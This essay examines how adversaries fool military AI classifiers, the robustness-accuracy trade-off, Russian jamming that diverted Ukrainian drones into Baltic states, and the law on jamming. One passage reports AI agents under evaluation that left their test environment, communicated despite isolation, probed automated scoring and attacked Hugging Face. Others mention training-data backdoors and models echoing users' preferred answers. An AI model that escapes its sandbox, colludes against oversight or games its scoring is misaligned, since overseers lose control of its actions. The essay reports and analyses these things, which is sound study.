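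The false-alarm rate also counts an attack on a plywood tank and an attack on a bus as the same kind of error. Ideally, the neighbour would want the software to get better at ruling out ordinary vehicles while staying just as easy to fool with decoys. Researchers have found reasons why ordinary training might produce something like this.

### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple mathematical case in which a classifier can't be both highly accurate and resistant to deception. The classifier must choose between two classes. One clue is right 95 per cent of the time, and an attacker can't reverse it. The classifier also has many weak clues, each almost useless alone. Their average is right more than 99 per cent of the time, but an attacker can reverse it by shifting each weak clue slightly.

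In 100 typical cases, the sturdy clue is wrong in five. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate can make only one mistake, so it must get at least four of those five right, which it can do only by following the faint clues instead of the sturdy one. The attacker takes the other 95 cases and reverses the faint clues. These cases then look exactly like those in which the sturdy clue is wrong, so the classifier follows the faint clues in at least four fifths of them. It therefore makes at least 76 mistakes and gets at most 19 cases right.

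In this setting, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ is right at most 19δ of the time under attack. If ordinary accuracy drops from 99 to 96 per cent, the maximum accuracy under attack rises from 19 to 76 per cent. A classifier that ignores the faint clues scores 95 per cent with or without the attack. More data would not remove the trade-off, because it comes from the clues themselves.

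*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that attackers needed smaller changes to an image to fool the more accurate ones. On one curve fitted to the results, a rise in accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent cuts the necessary change by about two thirds. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model has to be sensitive to small differences to tell breeds of dog apart, and attackers can exploit that sensitivity.

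Hoffman illustrates the buyer's choice with two self-driving cars. In normal conditions, one might crash once in a million miles and the other, which is harder to fool, once in a hundred thousand. The first is the better car unless somebody is likely to try to fool it. In wartime, an enemy will certainly try to fool an attack drone, so its owner may accept more ordinary mistakes, which could include attacks on buses, to make it harder to deceive.

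This trade-off may not always hold. The attacker in the mathematical case can alter every clue by a small, exact amount, whereas the neighbour has to work with nets and paint seen from the air through dust. Tsipras and colleagues also found that when training pictures are scarce, training against attacks can improve ordinary accuracy, most clearly on a simple set of handwritten digits. Militaries often have few pictures of the enemy's newest equipment, so this training might make a drone both more accurate and harder to fool, leaving a neighbour who hoped for a fragile drone worse off.

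*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that greater accuracy can backfire when robustness is below one half. For example, a disturbance might flip six in ten of a two-class model's answers, regardless of whether they were right. Most right answers would become wrong and most wrong ones right, so a model that started with more right answers would end with fewer. A model with 80 per cent ordinary accuracy would get 44 per cent right under the disturbance, while one with 90 per cent would get only 42. If the disturbance flips fewer than half of the answers, greater accuracy helps.

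*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the trade-off to shortcuts, such as recognising wolves by the snow behind them. Removing a shortcut lowers accuracy in the setting where it worked. The paper proposes relying on features causally connected to the answer, which should keep working when the surroundings change. If engineers could do this reliably for vehicles, their drone would recognise buses on farm tracks and be harder to fool with false surroundings. This would please the owner but not the neighbour, which had hoped the drone would be fragile.

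An owner can also protect the weapon without hardening the classifier. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, accept that existing defences lower accuracy but argue that other design choices may avoid that loss. A drone could carry a heat sensor as well as a camera, for example, so that a trick would have to fool both. But a second sensor isn't a complete answer. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared models that combine several kinds of input and found that the more accurate ones tended to stay ahead when inputs were imperfect. Several of them lost accuracy faster than other models, though, so a large lead on clean data could shrink in the field.

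### Which safety measures rise with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether the AI models that score well on safety tests are just the more capable ones. They ranked models by capability and by each safety measure, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety measure. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

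Image classifiers' capability was measured by their ordinary accuracy, which had a correlation of 97.9 per cent with accuracy on naturally difficult photographs. Resistance to deliberate attack also counts as robustness, but its correlation with ordinary accuracy was −41.8 per cent, so it did not improve along with general skill.

That is close to what the neighbour would wish for, but the evidence has limits. All 63 models in the comparison had been trained against attacks, so it doesn't show what happens when engineers harden an ordinary model. A correlation between models also can't establish that making a particular drone more accurate will make it easier to fool. And the pictures were photographs of everyday objects that no enemy was trying to hide.

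The pattern was just as uneven outside image recognition. Scores on about half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined largely tracked general capability. More capable language models scored higher on knowledge of everyday ethics, but they were also more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer. A government that hears a rival announce "safer" targeting software should therefore ask which measure improved, because the claim could be true even if the software had only become better at targeting.

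Calibration was one of the properties that correlated only weakly with capability. A classifier is well calibrated if, when it reports 70 per cent confidence, it is right 70 per cent of the time. Across 44 image models, the correlation between accuracy and a direct measure of calibration error was 15.2 per cent. Another common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 98.5 per cent with accuracy, because it partly measures accuracy itself. Improving calibration offers a way to make a drone more cautious without first making it better at finding tanks.

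### Letting the drone hold its fire

Besides attacking or ignoring a vehicle, a drone can abstain, which means holding its fire and asking an operator. Suppose the designer sets the old software in the hypothetical example, with its separation of 2, to attack at scores above 2, ignore everything below 1 and refer the cases in between. The drone would then immediately attack half of the tanks and refer another 34 per cent to the operator. It would immediately attack 2.3 per cent of the buses and refer 14 per cent.

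If the operator makes no mistakes, the drone has a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2.3 per cent, the same as the upgrade to a separation of 3 gave at a threshold of 2. Abstention can therefore replace better recognition as long as the operator is reachable and attentive. In the valley with 100 tanks and 1,000 buses, the operator would have to judge about 170 vehicles, four out of five of them buses.

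The neighbour can still jam the link. If the drone holds its fire whenever it gets no answer, jamming cuts its hits to 50 per cent and leaves false alarms at 2.3 per cent, which is what the neighbour wanted from a higher threshold. If the drone attacks the doubtful cases on its own, hits stay at 84 per cent but false alarms rise to 16 per cent. In war, the owner has the same reason to choose this more dangerous setting as it has to remove a shutdown that the enemy can trigger.

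Abstention also works better against accidental confusion than against deliberate deception. A bus half hidden by trees may receive a middling score and go to the operator. A successful trick may never score in the range for referral, because altered pictures can make a classifier give wrong answers with high confidence, as Tsipras and colleagues point out. Good calibration on ordinary pictures does not rule this out. An owner that wants protection from decoys will therefore need something other than abstention, and the neighbour can be fairly relaxed about a drone that refers unclear images to its operator.

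### What a test can establish

The owner has to measure these percentages before trusting them. If a drone attacks none of 3,000 buses, each in an independent trial, the owner can be about 95 per cent confident that it would attack fewer than one in a thousand. This holds only if the buses in the trials resemble those the drone will encounter. Three thousand pictures of buses taken in one valley in June are much weaker evidence of how the drone will perform in January.

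Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how repeated testing can make this worse. If engineers train a weapon on pictures of many climates but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after every test, they may tune it to European conditions. It can then do worse in the tropics, even though its training included them. Commanders may be slow to notice, since they can't easily inspect why the classifier gives its answers.

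Older software has also failed for lack of realistic testing. The Patriot air-defence system originally ran for a few hours at a time. Slayton recounts that in the 1991 Gulf War, crews left it running for days to defend against ballistic missiles, and a small timing error grew until the system missed a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. Corrected software arrived the next day. The failure resulted from a change in how the system's owner used it and involved no enemy deception.

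Testing against an opponent is harder still. Scharre notes that militaries can rehearse take-offs and refuelling accurately in peacetime but have little realistic data on how an enemy will adapt. He worries that a system could work perfectly in training and fail badly in war. Hoffman adds that there are far too many possible deceptive inputs to test them all. He cites a group that in 2020 defeated 13 published defences, all of which had already been tested against repeated attacks.

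The limits of testing favour the neighbour a little. The owner can freely photograph the neighbour's buses on the open road, while the disguises the neighbour would use in wartime may not exist yet. With a decent testing programme, the owner can therefore gather good evidence that the drone spares ordinary traffic long before it has comparable evidence that the drone will find a hidden tank. But the same gap means the owner may discover only after the shooting starts that the drone dangerously confuses disguised tanks with civilian lorries.

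Weapons also differ from antivirus software, the main concern of Hoffman's paper. Hackers can probe a computer defence all day and learn from one another's successes, while enemies encounter autonomous weapons in separate engagements. A flaw in a drone may therefore go unnoticed by both sides for years.

### Powerful systems outside their owner's control

A badly controlled weapon can still be a capable one, because a system can be very good at a task nobody gave it. A drone that can't tell buses from tanks does waste missiles, and a neighbour might take comfort from such cases, thinking that a badly controlled weapon will probably be a poor one.

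The clearest recent example is an incident in July 2026, although it involved civilian AI systems rather than weapons. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of them left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

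The agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A mistake in the test had given many of them impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have grown out of efforts to learn how the automatic scoring worked. By dividing the work, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked their own scores by running experiments to collect information for the others. Military planners would value such coordination in a force that was following orders.

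The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and sifted more than a thousand very long records with AI tools, which they call often unreliable. Some activity was also missing from the data, so the counts are approximate. Neither problem would change the conclusion that the agents were capable, since they did well at much of what they attempted after failing completely to stay within their assignment.

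A drone that cannot plan could show the same combination. Suppose a clerk loads the wrong list of targets, and the drone looks for fuel lorries when its commanders wanted it to attack radars. With a separation of 3 and a threshold of 2, it would find and attack 84 per cent of the lorries.

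## What happens when a state makes its enemy's weapons miss?

A drone that misses its target still comes down somewhere, often with a live warhead. If the neighbour on the disputed border jams or deceives the drone, it may land in a nearby village or in a country outside the war. The drone's owner will also respond, perhaps with a model that doesn't need a radio link. Britain had to consider the first of these effects in 1944, and several countries around the Baltic Sea have experienced it since March 2026.

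### The errors a defender can cause

In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, the legal researcher Kwik (2024) classifies the errors a defender might try to cause in an enemy's AI. The table applies his categories to the border drone.

| Error | What the defender wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The weapon attacks its owner's forces | The drone fires at its owner's tanks |
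| Civilian false positive | The weapon hits civilians, which discredits its owner | The drone fires at a market |
| Agnostic false positive | The weapon wastes its shots on anything else | The drone fires at a bus, a barrel or a tree |
| Specific false negative | The weapon sees something that makes it hold fire | The software detects a crowd that isn't there and cancels the attack |
| Agnostic false negative | The weapon fails to recognise its target | The software takes the radar for a shed, or for nothing at all |
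| Random drop | The weapon becomes less accurate in any way | The drone may still hit the radar, or an empty field, or a house |

Random drop is the easiest of these to achieve because any error will do, and the software can make many errors besides the few the defender would prefer. Suppose the drone's software chooses among ten labels, and a disturbance scrambles it so badly that each label becomes equally likely. It will then be wrong nine times in ten, but give any particular wrong answer only one time in ten. Causing a particular error also requires knowing which error a paint pattern produces, and the defender can't check this without a copy of the enemy's software, which it seldom has.

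More selective errors take more preparation. To make the drone ignore the neighbour's soldiers and fire on its owner's soldiers, the neighbour might need a backdoor, which Kwik describes as a hidden response that an attacker plants in the training data and later triggers with a chosen sign. Smoke makes a guided bomb less likely to hit its target and requires no access to the training data, but the bomb may land in a field or in a town, and whoever laid the smoke has little influence over which.

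The cheapest way to make a weapon miss gives the defender the least control over who gets hurt. An attack that would have succeeded can fail harmlessly, or it can fail and still hurt people. An outsider who sees only the wreckage will also struggle to tell what the defender wanted, since a burnt-out bus looks the same whether the defender meant the drone to hit civilians or didn't care what it hit.

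### The flying bombs of 1944

In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless jet aircraft, at London. An autopilot kept each bomb on its heading, and a small propeller in the nose measured the distance until the bomb dived. The guidance used no radio link that the British could interfere with. But the launch crews across the Channel couldn't see where their bombs landed, which they needed to know to correct the range.

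The crews were aiming at Tower Bridge, but on average the bombs fell a few kilometres short, in south-eastern districts such as Dulwich. German intelligence asked its agents in Britain to report when and where the bombs exploded. British intelligence controlled those agents. True reports would lead the Germans to lengthen the range and hit the crowded centre, but if the reports were invented, the Germans might find out and stop trusting agents whom the Allies also needed for deceptions about the fighting in France.

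R. V. Jones, a scientist in British intelligence, suggested that the agents report the real locations of bombs that had flown too far, in the north-west of the city, with the real times at which other bombs had fallen short. A German officer who matched the times to his launch records would conclude that the short bombs had overshot. If the bombs were falling four kilometres short on average and the reports persuaded him that they were going two kilometres too far, he would reduce the range by two kilometres, and the bombs would then fall six kilometres short.

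The plan moved the danger from some Londoners to others. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for home security, objected that the government had no right to decide that people in one district should die instead of people in another. Supporters replied that fewer people would die in total, because the outer suburbs were less crowded. Jones's own parents lived in the area where he wanted the bombs to keep falling.

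The plan looks worthwhile if *A* > *wD*, where *A* is the harm the deception is likely to avert in one place, *D* is the harm it is likely to cause in another, and *w* is the weight the government gives to people in the second place compared with the first. The plan's supporters counted all Londoners equally (*w* = 1) and expected *A* to be larger than *D*. Morrison objected that ministers should not make this exchange at all, so better casualty estimates would not have answered his objection.

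The deception went ahead despite his opposition, but officials settled for discouraging the Germans from lengthening the range. Some V-1s carried radio transmitters that showed the bombs falling short, but the launch unit trusted the agents more. It is uncertain how many lives the deception saved, because nobody knows what corrections the Germans would otherwise have made. It also had only a few weeks to work, because the Allied armies had overrun the launch sites in northern France by early September.

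Kwik cites British false reports that led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods as an example of an agnostic false positive. The V-1 plan fits that category only loosely, because the planners cared where the bombs fell and chose the less crowded side. They also answered to a cabinet in which a minister could speak for the people on that side. When a state diverts a weapon across a border, nobody in its government has the job of speaking for the people there.

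### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states and Finland

In 2026 Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Baltic ports from which Russia ships oil. The war in Iran had raised the price of oil, and Ukraine wanted to cut the Kremlin's income. Its drones flew up to 1,000 kilometres, close to the borders of Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Finland, all members of NATO. Russia defended the ports partly with electronic interference.

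The first group of stray drones came down in the last week of March. Military Times reported that a Ukrainian drone crashed in the Varena district of Lithuania on the night of Monday 23 March, after an attack on Primorsk. Early on Wednesday 25 March, a drone exploded in the Krāslava region of Latvia at about 2:30, and at 3:43 another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga. It damaged the chimney but hurt nobody, and the plant kept generating power. Air defences intercepted none of the three drones. Two more came down in Estonia on 31 March.

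Finland found three drones in late March, one of them on a frozen lake, and a fourth in April. All four carried explosives, but only one exploded when it fell, according to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026). They crashed in uninhabited places and did no damage.

The strike with the largest political consequences came on 7 May, at an oil depot in Rezekne, a Latvian city about 40 kilometres from Russia. It damaged four empty tanks and started a small fire. The Media Line's *Drones That Hit Oil Facility in Latvia Likely Misdirected From Ukraine* reports that schools closed for the day. Reports differ on how many drones hit the depot. Latvian police confirmed two, according to Dovhaniuk's *Latvian police confirm two drones crashed into oil depot in Rezekne*, but Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*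 reports that only one of three drones over Latvia hit the depot, while another fell in a field and the third flew out again.

Latvia's defence minister resigned, and on 14 May Prime Minister Evika Silina announced that she would resign too. The drones were only part of the reason her government fell. According to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026), her coalition already had deep disagreements over national security, which the incident exposed.

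NATO pilots then began shooting down drones. On 19 May a Romanian jet destroyed one over southern Estonia, and NATO jets shot down others over Latvia in June and on 14 August. On 15 September they shot one down over Lithuania. It had probably entered from Belarus, but The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026) reported that its origin was still undetermined.

The incidents continued into the winter. On the night of 10–11 November at least four drones crossed into the Baltic states while Ukraine was attacking Ust-Luga, and the authorities told people to take shelter. One alert covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). Fighter pilots tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot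 down a drone*, 2026). On 27 November an unidentified drone briefly entered Latvia, which Daily Maverick's *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say* (2026) described as the latest incident there.

Estonia has published the fullest count. Its defence minister, Martin Herem, listed 39 Ukrainian drones that entered on 12 days of 2026, most for only minutes. Six came down in Estonia, including the one the Romanian pilot destroyed. More may have entered, since Herem concedes in ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) that Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

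### Did Russia steer the drones?

The best evidence on what sent the drones off course comes from Finland. Its police and border guard examined the wreckage, studied tracking data and exchanged information with other countries, including Ukraine. They concluded that all four drones were Ukrainian and that Ukraine had not aimed them at Finland. They also found that strong interference with satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, had pushed the drones off their route. This supports the view that interference disrupted the drones, but it doesn't establish that anyone chose where they would go.

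Estonian officials became less certain as they investigated. In March the head of the security service said the Auvere drone was Ukrainian. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that prosecutors closed the case in October because the explosion had left too little of the drone to establish its origin. They found no reason to think anyone had attacked Estonia on purpose. Latvia's military, by contrast, blamed Russian electromagnetic warfare for the August drone on the day the jets shot it down, before anyone had much time to study the debris.

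Rushton's *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia* quotes Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, as saying on 10 May that investigations had proved Russia was "deliberately diverting" the drones. Lithuania's foreign minister agreed that Russia was acting deliberately. Ukraine had an obvious interest in this explanation, since it had just apologised to an ally for a burning oil depot. Russia accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover, which Ukraine and the Baltic governments deny. Herem considers Ukraine's denial credible because thousands of drones have attacked targets near Estonia and so few have crossed the border.

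Only some kinds of interference can steer a drone. Jamming leaves it to rely on inertial navigation, in which small errors grow. A drone that flies 1,000 kilometres with an uncorrected heading error of three degrees ends up about 52 kilometres to one side, which would be enough to miss Ust-Luga and reach Auvere without anyone steering it.

Spoofing can move a drone in a chosen direction. Suppose a drone is flying north just inside Russia, and a transmitter makes it calculate a position 30 kilometres east of its real one. The autopilot turns west to get back on course, and the drone crosses into Estonia. The transmitter's operator can choose the size and direction of the false shift, but doesn't normally know the drone's planned route. To bring it down on a particular building, the operator would have to track the drone and keep adjusting the signal.

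Even a confirmed case of spoofing would therefore not prove intent, because a transmitter that sends the same false position to every receiver around a port could push drones into Estonia unintentionally. A recording of the signals, or a flight computer that survived the crash, would be better evidence of intent if it showed a false position that changed as the drone moved. Herem also lists mistakes in the drone's settings and damage from Russian gunfire as possible causes. He says nobody can explain with evidence why one of the November drones crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia.

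#### The depot and the onboard AI

Some commentators have suggested another explanation for Rezekne, which Just Security treats only as conceivable: the drone that hit the depot was using AI to find its target. Russian jamming forced it to rely on its own software, which mistook the Latvian oil tanks for similar-looking Russian ones. If so, neither Russia nor the programmers would have intended an attack on Latvia.

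The location gives the idea some support, because a drone that has lost its way is much more likely to fall in a forest or a field than on an oil tank. If two drones hit the same depot, as the police say, coincidence is harder to believe. But this could also happen without AI, because two drones with the same programmed target that receive the same false shift in position will end up in roughly the same wrong place. One of them might hit the tanks by luck.

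If the AI account is right, the software found oil tanks, as its programmers intended, but in the wrong country, so better target recognition would not have prevented the strike. A geographic limit could have stopped the attack, but only if the drone could still determine its location.

### Who bears the harm?

Countries outside the war suffered most of the damage from these strays. In Estonia, they broke a chimney. In Latvia, they damaged four tanks, and the government fell. People in Vilnius sheltered in underground car parks. An Associated Press overview on WTOP said in May that nobody had recently been killed or injured, and there were no reports of injuries from the November night either. The precautions are still a burden. Herem estimates that keeping Estonia's existing air defences on constant alert would take more than 1,000 people all year round.

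Ukraine lost the drones and some goodwill. In May, Estonia's then defence minister asked Ukraine to send its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible", and his Polish counterpart said Ukraine had to be more precise. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, told The Kyiv Independent that public support for Ukraine would suffer if the incidents continued.

Russia gains from all of this. Its interference protects the ports, and the complaints may lead Ukraine to use longer or more predictable routes. NATO jets now shoot down some Ukrainian drones, although probably only ones that had already missed. Russian officials have also used the crashes as propaganda. In the V-1 calculation's terms, Russia may give harm to Latvians a weight near zero, or a negative one if it sees damage to Ukraine's alliances as a benefit. In Kwik's scheme, deliberately diverting drones for that purpose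 would be a civilian false positive, and careless jamming would be random drop.

Russia's continued jamming isn't proof of malice. So far its neighbours have lost a chimney and some empty tanks to the interference and had many disturbed nights, while a successful attack on an oil port can do Russia great harm. Leaving aside that Russia started the war, even a government that cared about Latvians as much as about its own citizens might jam in those circumstances. Its concern would show in its other actions, which could include warning neighbours when drones were heading their way or avoiding spoofing that pushes drones towards the border.

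The Baltic governments have some ways to put pressure on Russia for diverting drones. They blame Russia for the incidents, Latvia has protested formally, and they are buying sensors and learning from Ukraine how to stop drones. Legal responsibility for stray drones might add to the pressure. But a damaged chimney hardly justifies military retaliation, and Estonian forces avoid firing towards Russia for fear of escalation. Antena 3's *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său* reports that Finland let two stray drones go in May because they were so close to the Russian border. This caution keeps these states out of the war, but it also gives Russia less reason to change its defences.

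On the disputed border, the neighbour wanted weapons that missed to do no harm because its own people were at risk. When the likely victims live in a third country, a miss that harms them can serve the defender almost as well as one that harms nobody.

### How jamming changes the next weapon

Kwik expects random drop to be especially good at persuading an owner to withdraw an unreliable weapon from the battlefield. That is plausible for an army that can wait, but Ukraine has not been able to, and it was still attacking Ust-Luga after eight months of stray drones. An owner that will not withdraw a weapon has to make it less dependent on whatever the enemy is disrupting. Designers in Ukraine have done this by replacing the radio link with a cable or by letting the drone finish the attack by itself.

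#### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it. The fibre carries video to the operator and commands to the drone, so there is no radio link to jam. Russian forces began using such drones widely in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed. The spool leaves less weight for explosives or batteries, and the fibre can snag or break. The fibre also limits the drone's range to a few tens of kilometres at most, so it cannot make a 1,000-kilometre flight to a Baltic port.

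A drone controlled through a cable is worse for the side under attack only in that it is more likely to hit its target. The operator can still call it off when a bus appears. Jamming has led the attacker to build a weapon that is more effective and easier to control than the radio drone the defender was jamming. The cable is therefore good evidence against the idea that electronic warfare must lead to autonomous weapons.

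#### Onboard guidance

Short-range attack drones are most exposed to jamming near the end of the flight, when they fly low and close to the enemy's jammers. Once the operator has selected a target, terminal guidance lets a drone such as the Switchblade finish the attack without its control link, but the operator may then be unable to call it off.

A few seconds of autonomy can make a drone much more likely to get past a jammer. Suppose a drone spends its last 20 seconds within the jammer's reach, and in each second it has a 5 per cent chance of losing the link for good. If it needs the link all the way, it gets through 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). If the operator can lock tracking software on to the target after five seconds, giving up at most 15 seconds of human control, the link lasts long enough 77 per cent of the time. Even if the software then loses the target in one case in five,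 the drone succeeds in 62 per cent of attacks.

If the enemy moves its jammers forward so that the link fails before the operator can see the target, locking on no longer helps. The owner can then accept fewer hits or let the software search for a target on its own, as Russia's V2U reportedly does. The same arithmetic makes the second option tempting.

Hit rates from the war are harder to interpret than those in the example. Herem, who commanded the Estonian Defence Forces before he became minister, says that Russian and Ukrainian air defences each stop up to 80 per cent of petrol-engined drones and a smaller share of jet-powered ones. At the top of that range, one petrol-engined drone in five gets through. But his figure is an estimate that covers guns and missiles as well as jamming and doesn't separate out drones with onboard guidance, so it can't show how much a change of guidance improves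 the hit rate.

Much of the information about short-range drones comes from the units that fly them and the companies that sell the guidance equipment, and both have reasons to report success. They may also calculate hit rates differently. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 break down or lose their link on the way, and 30 of the remaining 40 hit something. The hit rate is 30 per cent of the drones launched but 75 per cent of those that arrived. A company could claim a large improvement without having made any if it compared the first figure for its old drone with the second for its new one. A fair comparison would count every launch and use both drones against similar targets under similar jamming.

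Jamming is only one reason to build autonomy into drones. Hills and buildings can also block a radio signal, and trained pilots are scarce. An army that wants one person to direct ten drones needs software that can fly them. Some of this work would continue without jamming, though with less urgency.

The countries where stray drones fall add to this pressure. When Estonia and Poland ask Ukraine to control its drones better, Ukraine can do part of this through route planning. The rest requires navigation that works under jamming, which would also help more drones reach Ust-Luga. Estonia therefore has good reason to want Ukraine's drones to withstand Russian interference, which Russia does not want.

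## Who is responsible in law for a weapon that its target has led astray?

Alpha and Beta are at war. Beta launches several satellite-guided attack drones at Alpha's military headquarters, and Alpha jams satellite signals over a wide area to throw them off course. One drone veers into a nearby block of flats and kills several civilians. Maxime Nijs, a researcher at Ghent University, uses this case in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026) to ask what the law required of each side. Beta's drone killed the civilians, but it would not have hit the building without Alpha's jamming, so each government can plausibly blame the other.

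Beta probably didn't break the rule against directing attacks at civilians. It aimed at a headquarters, a lawful target, and lawyers usually judge an attacker by what it knew and decided beforehand, not by where the weapon landed. Alpha's position is less clear because lawyers disagree about whether jamming the drones was also an attack.

### What counts as an attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". If Alpha shoots down a drone, it has therefore attacked the drone, even if it was defending itself.

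Whether an operation counts as an attack matters because attackers have stricter duties. An attacker must check that its target is military and take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. It must also respect proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A state whose operation is not an attack must still take constant care to spare civilians, and must protect those under its control from the dangers of military operations as far as feasible. Kwik explains that under these looser rules, a defender still may not trick a weapon when doing so will obviously send it on a rampage through a crowded street. But the defender doesn't have to weigh less obvious risks to civilians against the military benefit.

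Radio interference isn't violent in itself, so it is hard to say whether it counts as an attack. Lawyers had the same difficulty with cyber operations, and most now consider an operation an attack if those behind it can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people or to damage or destroy objects. By that test, jamming an armed drone in flight might be an attack, but jamming a television broadcast isn't.

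Governments also disagree about what counts as damage. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, part of an online guide to cyber law from a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, lists Denmark, Israel and Peru among the states that count only physical damage. For others, including France, Germany and Japan, stopping the target from functioning can be enough. If Alpha's jamming made a drone turn round and land intact, only the second group would have grounds for calling it an attack.

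### A parry, a seizure of control or an attack?

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, compares diverting an incoming weapon to a fencer's parry. The defender redirects the violence away from its intended object but doesn't take over the weapon. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), he suggests that it may be hard to describe mere deflection as an attack, since the state that fired the weapon remains the violent actor. If the defender took complete control of a drone and used it against another state, there would be a strong argument that the defender had become the attacker. Boothby calls these thoughts preliminary and expects many difficult cases in between.

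His view appeals to a defender because Beta chose to send explosives into a city, and Alpha may have had only minutes to respond. But under his view, the law seems to treat the parry the same way whether the drone is over a lake or a housing estate, apart from the looser duty of constant care.

#### The Oslo Manual's rule on control

Dinstein and Dahl's *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) makes a similar distinction. It binds no state but is an influential attempt by a group of experts to set out the existing law. Under Rule 45, a person who "wrests control" of a weapon becomes responsible for its later use, according to how much control they had and for how long. If the person acts for a state, the state is also responsible for any wrongful act.

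The commentary deals with hackers who interfere with a weapon without fully controlling it. A hacker who knowingly directs the weapon at a target or category of targets, or who intends it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately, is responsible for the consequences. If the interference foreseeably makes the enemy's attack indiscriminate, the commentary says the hacker has probably breached only the looser duties. This last passage is awkwardly drafted because it refers back to the one about intent, but Kwik reads it as covering foresight alone and leaving the attacker's duties with the weapon's owner.

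Jamming isn't hacking, so the rule applies to Alpha only by analogy. Alpha picked no target and presumably didn't want the drone to hit the flats, so on Kwik's reading it would not have taken on Beta's duties as an attacker. Even when two sides fight for control of a weapon and it crashes among civilians, the Oslo Manual says that responsibility "may be impossible to attribute to either of them".

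#### Kwik's test of foreseeable harm

Kwik goes further and would give the defender an attacker's duties whenever it could foresee that its trick would make the weapon indiscriminate, even if it meant no harm. He reasons that many tricks against recognition software are invisible to people, so even a careful owner may not discover one until the weapon has fired. Bystanders would then have no protection unless the defender had to consider them.

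That reason is weaker for jamming, because Beta can expect Alpha to own jammers and a drone can detect that it has lost its satellite signal. But the test doesn't require the trick to be invisible, and under Kwik's approach Alpha would still have to ask where the drones were likely to come down.

Timing also affects what a defender can foresee. Suppose a defender corrupts a system's training data so that the system opens fire too readily, but its owner won't use it until next month. Kwik thinks the harm is too uncertain to make the sabotage an attack, although it may breach the duty of constant care. A hidden trigger that the defender sets off during a battle is much more likely to count as an attack, because the defender chooses the moment and the result. Defenders therefore have fewer duties under this test when they act long in advance, which is when a weapon's training data is easiest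 to corrupt.

The law also leaves a state largely free to make an enemy weapon hold its fire. But it forbids perfidy, which includes pretending to have protected status to mislead an enemy in order to kill. A patch on a uniform might make a drone classify Alpha's soldiers as Red Cross staff. Kwik leans towards the view that this isn't perfidy if it deceives only software, since the rule is about deceiving people. The case for calling it perfidy is stronger if a human operator sees the false label and calls off the strike.

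Investigators can't observe what a defender foresaw or wanted, so Kwik proposes that they infer it from the method. Someone who built a precise hidden trigger, for example, almost certainly wanted the result it produced. The weapon's owner may be the only party with records of what happened, and Kwik concedes that such evidence will often be missing or secret. He offers the test mainly to commanders who want to know their duties before they act.

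#### Nijs's case for calling it an attack

Nijs applies the standard of foreseeable harm to ordinary jamming. Alpha expects at least some of the drones to crash and be destroyed, and may also expect some to hit people. He sees strong grounds for calling the jamming an attack, particularly where Alpha expects civilian harm. He is unpersuaded by Boothby's point that the defender doesn't choose where the drone lands, because the accepted definition of an attack depends on whether physical harm was foreseeable, and harm to bystanders counts.

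Jamming an attack drone can still count as an attack even though the drone would have destroyed itself anyway. A drone that Alpha's gunners shoot down would also have destroyed itself, and Nijs treats shooting it down as an attack too.

Nijs doesn't accuse Alpha of targeting civilians. Alpha directed its operation at the drones, which are military objectives, and the deaths in the flats were incidental, even if Alpha foresaw that some might occur. But if Alpha had fed the drones false positions to steer them into a residential district in Beta, that would have been a plain violation.

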